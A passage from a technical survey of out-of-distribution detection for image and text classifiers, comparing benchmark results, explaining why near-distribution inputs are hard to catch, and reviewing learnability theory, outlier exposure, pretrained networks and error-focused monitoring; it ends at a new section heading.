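The table shows average AUROCs for eight scores. The first seven rows come from Zhang and colleagues. The last comes from *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection Enhancement*, which introduced SCALE. That paper used the OpenOOD v1.5 protocol for ImageNet but a different network and different outliers for CIFAR-100.

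| Score | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.803 | 0.778 | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| Energy | 0.809 | 0.798 | 0.759 | 0.895 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.587 | 0.694 | 0.554 | 0.743 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.802 | 0.829 | 0.770 | 0.864 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.802 | 0.824 | 0.711 | 0.902 |
| ViM | 0.750 | 0.817 | 0.721 | 0.927 |
| ASH | 0.782 | 0.806 | 0.782 | 0.957 |
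| SCALE | – | – | 0.814 | 0.965 |

On ImageNet, far-OOD detection has improved much more than near-OOD detection. Given pairs of one in-distribution and one OOD image, one minus the AUROC is the share that a detector ranks in the wrong order. Between softmax confidence, the 2016 baseline, and SCALE in 2023, this share fell by about three quarters for far-OOD images, from 14.8% to 3.5%, but by less than a quarter for near-OOD images, from 24.0% to 18.6%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the difference is partly because researchers mostly designed and tested their methods on far-OOD data.

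Progress was even smaller on CIFAR-100, where no score in the table beats softmax confidence on near-OOD images by more than 0.01. Softmax confidence and energy also did slightly worse on the far-OOD images than on the near-OOD ones. So outliers that look less like the training data aren't always easier to detect, at least for scores that use only the logits.

SCALE had a near-OOD AUROC of 0.814 and an FPR@95 of 59.8%, but the meaning of the FPR@95 depends on which class counts as positive. The SCALE paper describes normal images as positive. On that reading, a detector that accepts 95% of normal images also accepts about 60% of near-OOD images. But *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Plankton Recognition* (Han, He and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenOOD v1.5's FPR@95 as the share of normal images that a detector flags when it catches 95% of the outliers.

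Other results in the SCALE paper suggest that the second reading is right. The paper lists two results for energy on iNaturalist with a ResNet-50, one under the OpenOOD protocol and one with the metrics and test images from the ReAct paper. The AUROCs are almost the same (0.906 and 0.900), but the FPR@95 is 31.3% in one and 55.7% in the other. A change of positive class could produce a gap like this, although the test images also differ.

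The detector performs poorly on either reading of the 59.8% figure. Suppose it screens 10,000 images, of which 100 are near-OOD. If it accepts 59.8% of near-OOD images as normal, it catches about 40 of the 100 and raises about 500 false alarms. If it flags 59.8% of normal images, it catches 95 of the 100 and raises about 5,900 false alarms.

### Rankings change with the data and the network

Zhang and colleagues found no consistently best method. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, the near-OOD AUROC was 0.906 for nearest neighbours, 0.880 for softmax confidence and 0.753 for ASH. The order reversed on ImageNet, where nearest neighbours scored 0.711, softmax confidence 0.760 and ASH 0.782. A researcher who tested on only one dataset would have recommended a method that does worse than the softmax baseline on the other.

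Changing the network also changes the ranking. ASH and ReAct were two of the strongest methods on the ResNet-50, but they did much worse on two transformers, a ViT and a Swin. The relative Mahalanobis distance did much better on the transformers than on the ResNet. Both transformers classified about 81% of ImageNet images correctly, five points more than the ResNet-50, but they weren't clearly better for OOD detection. Zhang and colleagues suspect that most existing scores are tailored to convolutional networks such as ResNets.

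The training recipe can also affect detection. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* compared ResNet-18 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 with and without Mixup, which trains a network on blends of two images and their labels. Without Mixup, the average AUROC over six sets of outliers was 0.945 for energy and 0.934 for softmax confidence. With Mixup, the averages fell to 0.835 and 0.878. Classification accuracy rose slightly, from 95.5% to 95.8%, so an engineer who checked only accuracy would not have noticed that detection had become worse.

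Researchers had reported similar instability earlier. According to Han and colleagues, Tajwar and colleagues found in 2021 that distance-based detectors easily misclassify normal inputs close to the detection boundary. They also found that how well a score works depends on how much normal data is available, more so for some scores than others.

*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2026) tested how the best score depends on the network and on how far the outliers are from the normal data. It compared about twenty scores on a VGG-13, an older convolutional network trained from scratch, and a ViT pretrained on a large collection of images and then fine-tuned. The normal data were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with its classes merged into broader ones, and Tiny ImageNet.

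One study grouped outlier sets into near, middle and far by their distance from the normal data, measured with CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. This grouping doesn't use any detector's results, so it avoids the circularity in OpenOOD's grouping for ImageNet. It puts house numbers in the middle group for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, although OpenOOD counts them as far-OOD.

For the VGG-13, energy and the maximum logit were among the best scores on near outliers. On more distant outliers, scores based on the geometry of the features did better, such as those that compare an image's features with the typical features of a class. For the ViT, the strongest scores overall were GradNorm, which uses the size of a gradient, and a score that measures the error in reconstructing an image's features from the main directions of variation. No score was clearly best on the ViT's near outliers,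 where more scores were statistically tied for best than on its distant ones.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that the best score depends on the network, and they conclude that detection depends mainly on what the network has learned rather than on how sophisticated the score is. But the two networks differ in architecture, and only the ViT had learned from a larger collection, so the comparison can't separate the effects of architecture and training data. The study ranks methods by how often the predictions they accept are wrong, so its results aren't directly comparable with the AUROCs above.

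### Outliers that are normal, or too easy

An outlier set that contains normal objects makes every detector look worse. Suppose a share $c$ of the supposed outliers are really normal images and get the same range of scores as other normal images. A detector whose true AUROC is $A$ then has a measured AUROC of

$$(1 - c)A + 0.5c$$

because it can only guess on the mislabelled images. If a fifth of the set is normal, even a perfect detector scores only 0.9, and one with a true AUROC of 0.95 scores 0.86. Contamination can also change the ranking, because a detector gains by flagging some harmless peculiarity of the mislabelled images, such as their lighting.

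Zhang and colleagues removed 1,305 of the Places365 images used as outliers for CIFAR because their contents overlapped with CIFAR's classes. This overlap is harder to remove for ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, many of them common objects that can appear in the background of almost any photograph. Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO (No ImageNet Class Objects) in response.

Contamination doesn't explain most of the weakness on near-OOD images, because detectors also struggle on NINCO, whose images people checked by hand. With the ResNet-50, softmax confidence had an AUROC of 0.800 on NINCO and 0.721 on SSB-hard, while SCALE had 0.854 and 0.774. Given one in-distribution image and one NINCO image, SCALE still ranked them in the wrong order about one time in seven.

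Other test sets make detectors look better than they are. Liang and colleagues used resized versions of Tiny ImageNet and of LSUN, a collection of scenes. Zhang and colleagues left these sets out because the images have obvious artefacts that make detection trivial. A detector can score well on them by recognising traces of image processing rather than unfamiliar content.

Accurate results on distant outliers, reported alone, can also mislead readers about how well a method detects outliers that resemble the training data. On ImageNet's far-OOD sets, ViM had an AUROC of 0.927, against 0.852 for softmax confidence. On the near-OOD sets, ViM did worse, with 0.721 against 0.760. According to Zhang and colleagues, most outlier sets in the earlier literature belong in their far-OOD category.

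### Tuning on known outliers

Tuning a detector on the kind of outlier used in the test turns part of the problem into ordinary classification. A detector with adjustable weights for several layers can learn which layers separate images of house numbers from CIFAR-10 images. Those weights may be useless for images of textures, but a test on house numbers won't show this.

The full method from Lee and colleagues had the advantage of tuning when it reached an AUROC of 0.991 on house numbers with CIFAR-10 as the normal data. OpenOOD v1.5 includes a multi-layer version of the method, which averaged an AUROC of only 0.739 on CIFAR-10's far-OOD sets. On CIFAR-100's near-OOD sets, its AUROC was 0.463, worse than guessing. The networks differ, and house numbers are only one of the four far-OOD sets, so tuning may not account for the whole gap.

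ODIN also lost its advantage over softmax confidence when it was no longer tuned on images from each outlier set. When OpenOOD tuned it on separate validation outliers, with CIFAR-10 as the normal data, ODIN had a lower AUROC than softmax confidence on both near-OOD images (0.829 against 0.880) and far-OOD images (0.880 against 0.907). Liang and colleagues had reported that the choice of tuning outliers made little difference, but these results suggest that this doesn't hold more generally.

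Training the classifier itself on outliers raises the same problem. The outlier-exposure method from Hendrycks and colleagues scored a near-OOD AUROC of 0.883 on CIFAR-100, far above anything in the table. OpenOOD's training outliers came from 597 ImageNet classes that don't appear in the test, but Zhang and colleagues point out that these outliers resemble Tiny ImageNet, one of the two near-OOD test sets. On far-OOD images, which look quite different from the training outliers, the method scored 0.814. The relative Mahalanobis distance and nearest neighbours scored higher there without training on outliers.

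*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* also found that training on outliers helped less on larger datasets. On CIFAR-10, it raised the average AUROC of softmax confidence over six test sets from 0.934 to 0.986, close to the maximum of 1. The ImageNet test used the maximum logit as the detection score, and its unfamiliar classes were similar to those in ImageNet. The AUROC was 0.751 with ordinary training, 0.756 with outliers from the Places collection, and 0.726 with outliers from YFCC15M, a much broader collection. On a set of similar bird species, the AUROC fell from 0.793 to 0.738 with Places outliers and to 0.703 with YFCC15M outliers.

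The same work measured distances between features and found that the training outliers for the small benchmarks overlapped with the test outliers, which largely explains the method's success on those benchmarks. Outliers that represent everything a classifier might encounter are hard to find for a large dataset.

### Normal images with a changed appearance

Standard benchmarks take normal test images from the same source as the training images, so they don't measure how often a detector flags a familiar object with an unfamiliar appearance. Zhang and colleagues added three kinds of images to ImageNet's normal test set. Some had corruptions such as blur, others showed ImageNet objects in a different style, and the rest came from a second collection of the ImageNet test set. A detector was supposed to accept all of them.

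The near-OOD AUROC of most detectors fell by more than ten points. For softmax confidence, it fell from 0.760 to 0.608, close to the level that Hendrycks and Gimpel had called a failure, and the far-OOD AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.723. MOS, which sorts the classes into groups during training, had the smallest near-OOD drop, from 0.729 to 0.662, but it started below softmax confidence.

Some of these false alarms could still be useful. The classifier labelled only 54% of the enlarged normal set correctly, compared with 76% of the original, so it mislabelled many of the altered images. Flagging those images could prevent mistakes, but a flag would be a poor sign that an image shows a new kind of object.

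### Medical images and plankton

Results on everyday photographs don't transfer reliably to other kinds of image. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier describe OpenMIBOOD, a medical benchmark that Gutbrod and colleagues published in 2025. It tested 24 detectors on 14 datasets, and methods that worked on everyday photographs often failed. Scores based on features usually beat scores based on probabilities. ViM and its residual had done well on photographs but gave inconsistent results on the medical images. The detectors caught changes in how the images looked more easily than new medical content, which is a drawback if the main purpose is to find an unfamiliar disease.

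Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier attribute the advantage of feature-based scores to medical datasets, which often have fewer classes and less variation. They also describe a 2023 study by Bungert and colleagues that tested confidence scores on skin photographs, chest X-rays, microscope images and lung scans. The shifts included corrupted images, different data sources and unseen forms of disease. None of the more advanced scores consistently beat softmax confidence.

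ViM did much better on plankton, where Han and colleagues found it the best of 22 methods, especially on the far-OOD sets. They divided 92 categories of underwater images into 54 normal classes, 26 near-OOD classes of related organisms, and 12 far-OOD classes such as bubbles and fragments, and added standard image collections as further far-OOD data. Their design avoids a weakness of earlier plankton studies, which often took outliers from very different imaging conditions, so that a detector could succeed by recognising the camera.

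The reported scores are probably still too optimistic. Han and colleagues trained nine networks and reported each detector's best result across the nine. Choosing a network by its test results is another form of tuning on the test outliers. An engineer would have to choose a network before seeing the outliers, and might choose a worse one.

### Where the near-OOD gains came from

The improvement on ImageNet came partly from better scores and partly from further training. The SCALE paper helps separate the two because all of its ImageNet tests use a ResNet-50. Energy had a near-OOD AUROC of 0.759, and adding SCALE raised it to 0.814 without changing the network's weights. Ten more passes through the training images raised it to 0.827. Using those ten passes for ISH, which gives more weight to images with especially typical features, raised it to 0.840. The better score accounted for about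 two thirds of the total gain, and ISH added about as much as the extra training alone.

Training on more varied versions of the normal images also helped. AugMix mixes several randomly altered copies of each training image. It raised ASH's near-OOD AUROC from 0.782 to 0.822 in OpenOOD v1.5, and the SCALE paper reports 0.836 for AugMix with SCALE. Neither result required training on outliers. However, AugMix reduced SCALE's far-OOD AUROC from 0.965 to 0.960.

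In the 2025 tests of Mahalanobis++ by Müller and Hein, both the detector and the network made a large difference. With the SwinV2-B network, normalising the features almost halved the share of NINCO images accepted, a gain that came entirely from the detector. The resulting share was also more than ten percentage points lower than the average for Mahalanobis++ across all 44 networks.

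## Why inputs close to the training data are missed, and what has helped

Training a classifier doesn't reward features that separate its classes from everything else, so feature collapse can occur. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that this explains much of the difficulty with near-OOD images. Feature-based scores measure how unusual an input's features are, and logit-based scores measure how uncertain the network is about the label. An input from a new source can have typical features and get a confident label, so both kinds of score can miss it.

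### When the features are the same

Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on only three CIFAR-10 classes: aeroplanes, cats and trucks. It classified 95% of the images correctly. When they used dogs as the outliers, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. The features of dogs almost entirely overlapped with those of cats. A network needs to recognise little more than a furry animal to tell a cat from an aeroplane or a truck, and that doesn't separate cats from dogs.

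Scores based on logits can't fix this, because the network computes its logits from the same features. In a similar test, a small network trained on cars and trucks labelled dogs as trucks about as confidently as it labelled real trucks.

A network trained on ImageNet's thousand classes has to learn much finer distinctions. To test whether these are enough, Li and colleagues took four ImageNet classifiers (two ResNets and two ViTs) and three sets of outliers (textures, iNaturalist and ImageNet-OOD). The ImageNet-OOD images come from the larger ImageNet-21k collection, but their classes don't overlap with the standard thousand. For each network and outlier set, they trained a linear classifier on the network's features to separate normal images from outliers, and tested it on unseen images. They call this linear classifier an oracle because it learns from labelled outliers that a real detector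 wouldn't have.

Comparing a detector with the oracle splits its errors by cause. Suppose that on some set of outliers, the Mahalanobis distance has an AUROC of 0.75, a version that uses only the most helpful feature directions has 0.86, and the oracle has 0.90. The distance then ranks 25% of pairs wrongly. Of these 25 percentage points, 10 come from features that look the same for both groups, 11 from directions that only add noise, and 4 from other faults of the distance.

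On the harder outlier sets, even the oracle could not separate the two groups cleanly. Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible, which is a little too strong. A linear classifier has only one flat boundary, so it would fail on outliers that surround a cluster of normal images, although a detector that measures distance from the cluster could catch them. The test also uses only last-layer features, and an earlier layer may contain information that the last one has lost. Still, if a classifier trained on labelled outliers can't find a difference, a detector trained without outliers is unlikely to do better with the same features.

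### When the useful directions are unknown

The features of normal images and outliers often differ, but in only a few directions. To measure how much this matters, Li and colleagues found the main directions of variation in the normal images and outliers together. They kept the first 32, 64, 128 or 256, whichever gave the Mahalanobis distance its best AUROC on those outliers. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average, and for the ViTs it closed nearly all of the gap between the distance and the oracle.

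An engineer couldn't do this in practice, because the right directions depend on the outliers. With one of the ViTs, keeping the 32 directions found with ImageNet-OOD improved detection of ImageNet-OOD but made detection of textures and iNaturalist much worse. The relative Mahalanobis distance and ViM are designed to discount unhelpful directions using only normal data. On ImageNet-OOD, they did better than the plain distance for the ResNets, but about the same or worse for the ViTs.

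A one-dimensional example from Li and colleagues shows why a perfect model of normal data isn't enough. Normal inputs follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and outliers follow the same Gaussian shifted to a mean of 2. A detector with a perfect model of the normal data scores each input by its distance from 0, which gives an AUROC of 0.855. It gives −2 and 2 the same score, even though nearly all the outliers that far from 0 are positive. Ranking inputs from smallest to largest raises the AUROC to 0.921, but there would be no reason to choose that ranking without knowing where the outliers were.

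They found a similar conflict in real features. Starting from the Mahalanobis distance on a ResNet-50, they gradually replaced the estimated covariance with one that treats all directions equally. The Gaussians fitted normal images less and less well, but the AUROC on ImageNet-OOD steadily rose.

### When the network is unsure for another reason

Scores based on logits also have trouble with normal images on which the network has low confidence. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several of its classes, such as a desk with both a laptop and a mug. Li and colleagues used human annotations to find these photographs and tested how well the scores separated them from ImageNet-OOD. The AUROC was only about 0.6, because the network's confidence was often as low for a familiar scene with two possible labels as for an object that was not in its training data.

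Detectors also often miss inputs that are far from the training data. On the "striped" class of the textures collection, which usually counts as far-OOD, every logit-based score tested did about as well as guessing. Across 14 networks and three outlier sets, an average of 66.5% of outliers passed a softmax confidence threshold set to accept 95% of normal images.

Li and colleagues got similar results with text. They used BART, a language model further trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Its training pairs came from many genres, including fiction and transcribed conversation, and it was 96.3% accurate on new pairs of the same kind. With the threshold set to accept 95% of these new pairs, the logit-based scores also accepted 95% to 96% of pairs based on image captions, so they didn't separate the two sources at all. They accepted 83%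 to 88% of pairs made from questions about Wikipedia articles.

Ensembles detect unfamiliar inputs by looking for disagreement between several networks. This depends on the training data being limited. Adding normal training data makes the networks disagree less, but new kinds of input remain just as common. Li and colleagues tested this on three classes of image, using a related method that estimates the uncertainty in a network's last layer. As they added training images, detection got worse until it was close to that of a single ordinary network.

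### What theory allows

These experiments leave open whether a cleverer method could learn to detect outliers from normal data alone. Fang, Li and colleagues studied this mathematically in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022). In their setting, an algorithm receives $n$ labelled examples of normal data and no outliers. From these it picks a detector, which has to give normal inputs their correct labels and flag everything else. Detection is learnable for a collection of problems if some algorithm $A$ satisfies

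$$\mathbb{E}_S\left[R_D(A(S)) - \inf_{h \in H} R_D(h)\right] \le \epsilon(n)$$

for every problem $D$ in the collection. Here $S$ is the training data, $H$ is the family of detectors the algorithm can choose from, and $R_D$ is a detector's expected loss, which is roughly its error rate on a mixture of normal inputs and outliers. The bound $\epsilon(n)$ has to shrink to zero as $n$ grows. In words, with enough normal data, the algorithm must come close to the best detector in the family, whatever the outliers turn out to be and however common they are.

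If normal inputs and outliers can overlap, no algorithm can reliably learn the best detector from normal data alone. Suppose the normal data are photographs of dogs and the outliers are photographs of wolves. Half the photographs in each group are easy to recognise, and the other half could equally well show either animal. The detector must either accept or flag the ambiguous photographs. If 10% of inputs are wolves, accepting the ambiguous photographs gives an error rate of 5% and flagging them gives 45%. If 90% are wolves, the error rates are reversed. The training data contain only dogs, so they are the same in both cases, and an algorithm can't use them to determine which rule is better, however many photographs are added.

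Fang and colleagues express this as a condition that every learnable collection must meet. If $\alpha$ is the share of outliers, then

$$\inf_h R^\alpha(h) = (1-\alpha)\inf_h R^{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha \inf_h R^{\text{out}}(h)$$

where $R^{\text{in}}$ is the loss on normal inputs, $R^{\text{out}}$ is the loss on outliers, and $R^\alpha$ is their weighted average. The condition means that a detector can be as good as possible on normal inputs and on outliers at the same time. In the example, accepting everything gives no errors on dogs and flagging everything gives none on wolves, so the right side is zero. The left side is 5% when either animal makes up 10% of the inputs, so the condition fails.

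Their main results, leaving out some technical assumptions, are as follows.

| Assumption about the inputs | Can detection be learned from normal data? |
|---|---|
| Outliers can be anything | No, except for trivial families of detectors |
| Outliers never overlap with normal data, and there are infinitely many possible inputs | No, for neural networks of a fixed size |
| Outliers never overlap with normal data, and there are finitely many possible inputs | Yes, with a large enough network |
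| There are finitely many possible sources of normal data | Yes, if and only if one detector can be nearly the best on normal data and on every allowed kind of outlier |
| Normal data and outliers together cover the input space fairly evenly | Yes, if some detector in the family makes no errors |
| There is a minimum distance between outliers and normal data | Yes, and nearest neighbours is one method that works |

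In the second row, a perfect rule exists because there is no overlap, but the family of detectors may not contain it. For example, a detector that can only make one straight cut can't accept two groups of normal inputs and reject the outliers between them. Any cut will accept some outliers or reject some normal inputs, and which error is better again depends on how common the outliers are, which is unknown.

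The third row formally applies to digital images, because each pixel value is one of 256 numbers, but this helps very little in practice. The number of possible CIFAR-sized images has more than 7,000 digits, and a guarantee that covers every possible arrangement of normal images and outliers could require an enormous share of those images as training data.

The last row is the most useful because it matches what happened with far-OOD images. If outliers are always at least some fixed distance from normal data, an algorithm can collect enough normal examples to fill in the normal region and then flag anything too far from all of them. For near-OOD images, Fang and colleagues say only that some tasks may involve overlap and so may not be learnable, leaving the general question open. Photographs of dogs and cats hardly overlap, but their features in the three-class network did, so a detector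 that receives only those features has the same problem as with dogs and wolves.

These worst-case theorems rule out a guarantee for a whole collection of problems, but a detector can still do well on many problems in it. Fang, Li and Liu (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extend the theory to the measures researchers normally use. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, think the existing theory is too pessimistic, given that detectors work reasonably well in practice. They distinguish uniform learnability, in which one amount of training data must be enough for every problem, from a weaker version in which the amount can depend on the problem. Several of the negative results become positive under the weaker version.

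### Training on outliers

One way to supply what normal data lack is to train on outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues called this outlier exposure in 2018. They take a trained classifier and continue training it on normal images and on a large, varied collection of other images, with the loss

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[-\log p_y(x)\right] + \lambda \, \mathbb{E}_{x'}\left[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p_k(x')\right]$$

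Here $x$ is a normal image with label $y$, $x'$ is an outlier, and $p_k$ is the softmax probability of class $k$. The left term is the usual classification loss. The right term is smallest when the network gives all $K$ classes the same probability on outliers. With ten classes, an outlier contributes 2.30 to the average in the right term if every class gets 10%, and 4.15 if one class gets 91% and the others get 1% each. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.5 for images.

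For the two CIFAR datasets, the training outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures from the web. For Places365, they came from the larger ImageNet collection. The table shows the AUROC of softmax confidence before and after this training.

| Normal data | Test outliers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Average of all sets | 0.893 | 0.978 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.879 | 0.933 |
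| CIFAR-100 | Average of all sets | 0.731 | 0.879 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.754 | 0.757 |
| Places365 | Average of all sets | 0.665 | 0.906 |
| Places365 | Places69 (new kinds of scene) | 0.615 | 0.631 |

The averages rose a lot, but two of the three near-OOD results hardly changed. The averages include sets of random noise and computer-generated blobs, which are much easier to learn to reject.

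The training outliers didn't have to look like the test outliers, and their variety mattered more. A classifier of house numbers, trained with ordinary photographs as outliers, also got better at detecting emojis and letters from street signs. When Hendrycks and colleagues used classes from CIFAR-100 as outliers for a CIFAR-10 classifier, going from 10 classes to 30 clearly improved detection, but adding more made almost no difference. Training on normal images with added noise didn't help the network detect new outliers, because it memorised the noise pattern.

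A related idea is to add an extra class for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network then put bottles and cans in the extra class, since they resemble cups, but it failed on hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more than cups or skyscrapers. What it learned about one kind of outlier did not carry over to others, as was also the case with the helpful directions among the features.

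Outlier exposure can also make a classifier less accurate. Li and colleagues trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in the usual way and another with outliers from 597 ImageNet classes. They tested both on images of familiar classes whose appearance had changed, including images from other collections and images with blur, fog and 13 other corruptions. Outlier exposure lowered accuracy on these images by more than 10%. Training a network to be unsure about a wide range of unfamiliar images seems to also make it less sure about classes it knows, such as dogs, when they look different from the training images.

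It also clearly reduced accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues had found almost no effect (the error rate rose from 5.16% to 5.27%). The two experiments used different networks, outliers and training schedules, so how much accuracy falls probably depends on these choices.

### Large pretrained networks

Training on a wider range of images can help a network learn features it wouldn't have needed for its own classes. In 2021, this produced the largest improvement on a standard near-OOD test. In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) fine-tuned networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k on CIFAR-100 and used CIFAR-10 as the outliers. The best earlier AUROC on this pair was about 0.85.

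| Network | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | Mahalanobis | Softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiT, smaller ResNet | 87.0% | 0.817 | 0.812 |
| BiT, larger ResNet | 91.6% | 0.901 | 0.837 |
| MLP-Mixer | 90.4% | 0.953 | 0.902 |
| ViT | 91.0% | 0.955 | 0.919 |
| ViT combined with a ResNet | 91.7% | 0.962 | 0.921 |

Fort and colleagues tried the task themselves to get a rough idea of how well people would do, and got an AUROC of 0.96. They had an advantage over the networks because they only had to remember the ten CIFAR-10 classes, not the hundred normal ones. They don't claim this is the best a person could do, but it suggests the ViT was close to the limit set by such small, blurry pictures.

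The obvious objection is that the CIFAR-10 outliers were not new to the network. ImageNet-21k has thousands of categories, including ordinary animals and vehicles like those in CIFAR-10, so the network had learned to recognise cats and lorries before fine-tuning made CIFAR-100 its "normal" data. Li and colleagues found evidence for this when they compared 54 networks on ImageNet-OOD, whose images come from ImageNet-21k. Networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k had a much higher AUROC than comparable networks, although they were hardly more accurate on ImageNet.

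Prior exposure can't be the whole explanation. BiT was also pretrained on ImageNet-21k, yet the larger BiT had an AUROC of only 0.901, compared with 0.955 for a ViT that was slightly less accurate on CIFAR-100. So the architecture also matters, or at least how well it uses pretraining.

Fort and colleagues also tested whether the pretraining labels were responsible. A ViT pretrained without labels had an AUROC of 0.888. They compared it with a ViT pretrained with labels, whose fine-tuning they stopped early so that the two were about equally accurate. The second ViT had an AUROC of 0.931. Labels therefore helped, but the ViT pretrained without them still beat the earlier record. This test doesn't answer the objection about exposure, because a network can learn what cats look like from unlabelled pictures of them.

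How much the objection matters depends on the use. Pretraining on everyday objects is a fair and practical way to prepare a product classifier that will mostly encounter everyday objects it wasn't built to sort. But no pretraining collection is known to contain a disease that nobody has described, so for a detector meant to find one, results on CIFAR-10 probably overstate how well it will do.

A few labelled outliers helped even more. Fort and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the ViT's features with one example from each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, and the AUROC rose to 0.987. With ten examples of each, it reached 0.995. In another test, they gave CLIP, the network that matches pictures with captions, only the names of the outlier classes, and it achieved an AUROC of 0.948. These high scores depend on knowing which outliers to expect.

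Larger networks have reduced errors on near-OOD images but not eliminated them. The largest that Li and colleagues tested was DINOv2 ViT-G/14, a ViT trained on a huge collection of unlabeled internet images. Even the oracle, using this model's features, misranked more than 5% of pairs on ImageNet-OOD. The best of six ordinary scores did worse than the oracle, and choosing the right directions would have closed much of the gap. With DINOv2, softmax confidence accepted 56% of the outliers, compared with 77% for a ResNet-50, and the maximum logit accepted 45%, compared with 80%. Li and colleagues call progress in separating the features of near-OOD images extremely slow.

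### Catching errors instead of outliers

Some researchers think that the goal itself is wrong. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that a safety monitor should flag the inputs a model gets wrong, wherever they come from. For a model $f$ and a correct answer $\Omega(x)$, they define the model's scope as

$$\mathcal{D}_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$$

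and the monitor should flag everything outside it. Two models with the same training data can have different scopes, so the right flags depend on the model. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, a 2024 study of how to set a monitor's threshold, adopts the same goal. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which deals with landing by camera, treats OOD detection as at best a rough substitute for detecting errors.

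Part of the argument is that "out-of-distribution" has no clear boundary. Guérin and colleagues brightened CIFAR-10 test images in steps, and a ResNet-34's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. No particular step marks where the images became OOD, but the network's prediction for each image can be checked against its label.

Detecting OOD inputs and catching the network's errors also require flagging different images. Suppose a detector receives the 10,000 original images and the 10,000 images from the first brightening step, and flags exactly the brightened ones. It is a perfect OOD detector. The network mislabels 630 of the originals and 1,960 of the brightened images, so the detector catches 76% of all errors. But 8,040 of its 10,000 flags are on images that the network labelled correctly.

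Guérin and colleagues tested whether this matters for real detectors, using six of them, including softmax confidence, energy and the Mahalanobis distance. They used two networks and 27 sets of outliers, made up of new classes, altered images and adversarial examples. They found that very good results at detecting OOD inputs could give a false impression of safety, and that comparing detectors on OOD inputs did not identify the one that was best at catching errors. Removing misclassified training images before fitting the detectors improved them. A cat that the network misclassifies as a dog probably has features unlike those of other cats, so a detector fitted to that image learns to accept an input the network gets wrong.

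Some of the failures described above disappear if the detector's goal is to flag inputs the network gets wrong, rather than all unfamiliar inputs. Accepting a brightened photograph can then be right if the network still labels it correctly. The image-caption pairs that the detector accepted based on BART's scores use the same three labels as BART's training data, so accepting them is a mistake only where BART's answer is wrong. Low confidence on photographs with several possible labels is a useful warning if the network is more often wrong about them.

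Changing the goal from detecting outliers to detecting errors doesn't help with new classes. A network trained only on aeroplanes, cats and trucks has no correct label for a dog, so every dog is both an outlier and an error. The monitor still accepts it because the dog's features look like a cat's. The monitor now also has to catch the network's mistakes on ordinary cats.

Guérin and colleagues point out that errors are easy to count, because researchers can compare a model's answers with the labels in a dataset. That makes error detection a better way to grade monitors on known data. But it doesn't measure how well a monitor will handle kinds of input that are missing from the labelled data.

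## Detecting unfamiliar text with language models

The scores developed for images also work on text, with some changes. A language model has already been trained on much of the web, so few ordinary texts are entirely new to it, and "normal" has to be defined more narrowly. *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (Uppaal, Hu and Li, 2023) defines it by the dataset for a particular task, whatever the model learned from earlier. If that dataset consists of newsgroup posts, a film review is out-of-distribution, even though the model was probably trained on many film reviews.

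Texts also vary in length. A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a list of activations for each one. A detector has to combine these lists into one score, or into one list of numbers for the whole text, called an embedding.

A language model gives each possible next token a probability based on the tokens before it, so an engineer can use it to compute a text's likelihood without training a separate density model.

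### Perplexity

Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens gives the probability of the text, but this falls as the text gets longer. If every token has a probability of 1/4, a text of ten tokens has a probability of about one in a million, and a text of twenty tokens has a probability of about one in a trillion. Perplexity removes this effect by averaging over the $T$ tokens:

$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right)$$

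Here $x_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before token $t$. Both texts have a perplexity of 4, as if the model were choosing among four equally likely tokens at each step. A detector treats high perplexity as a sign of unfamiliar text.

Fluent text on a new subject can have a normal perplexity, because grammar and common phrases determine most of the tokens in a sentence. Suppose a normal sentence has 20 tokens, of which 18 have a probability of 0.5 and two, specific to the subject, have a probability of 0.1. Its perplexity is 2.35. In a sentence on a new subject, those two tokens might have a probability of only 0.01, which raises the perplexity to 2.96. A sentence on the usual subject in an unusual, chatty style might have a probability of 0.3 for every token, which gives a perplexity of 3.33. A detector that flags high perplexity would flag the chatty sentence before the one on a new subject.

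### Style against meaning

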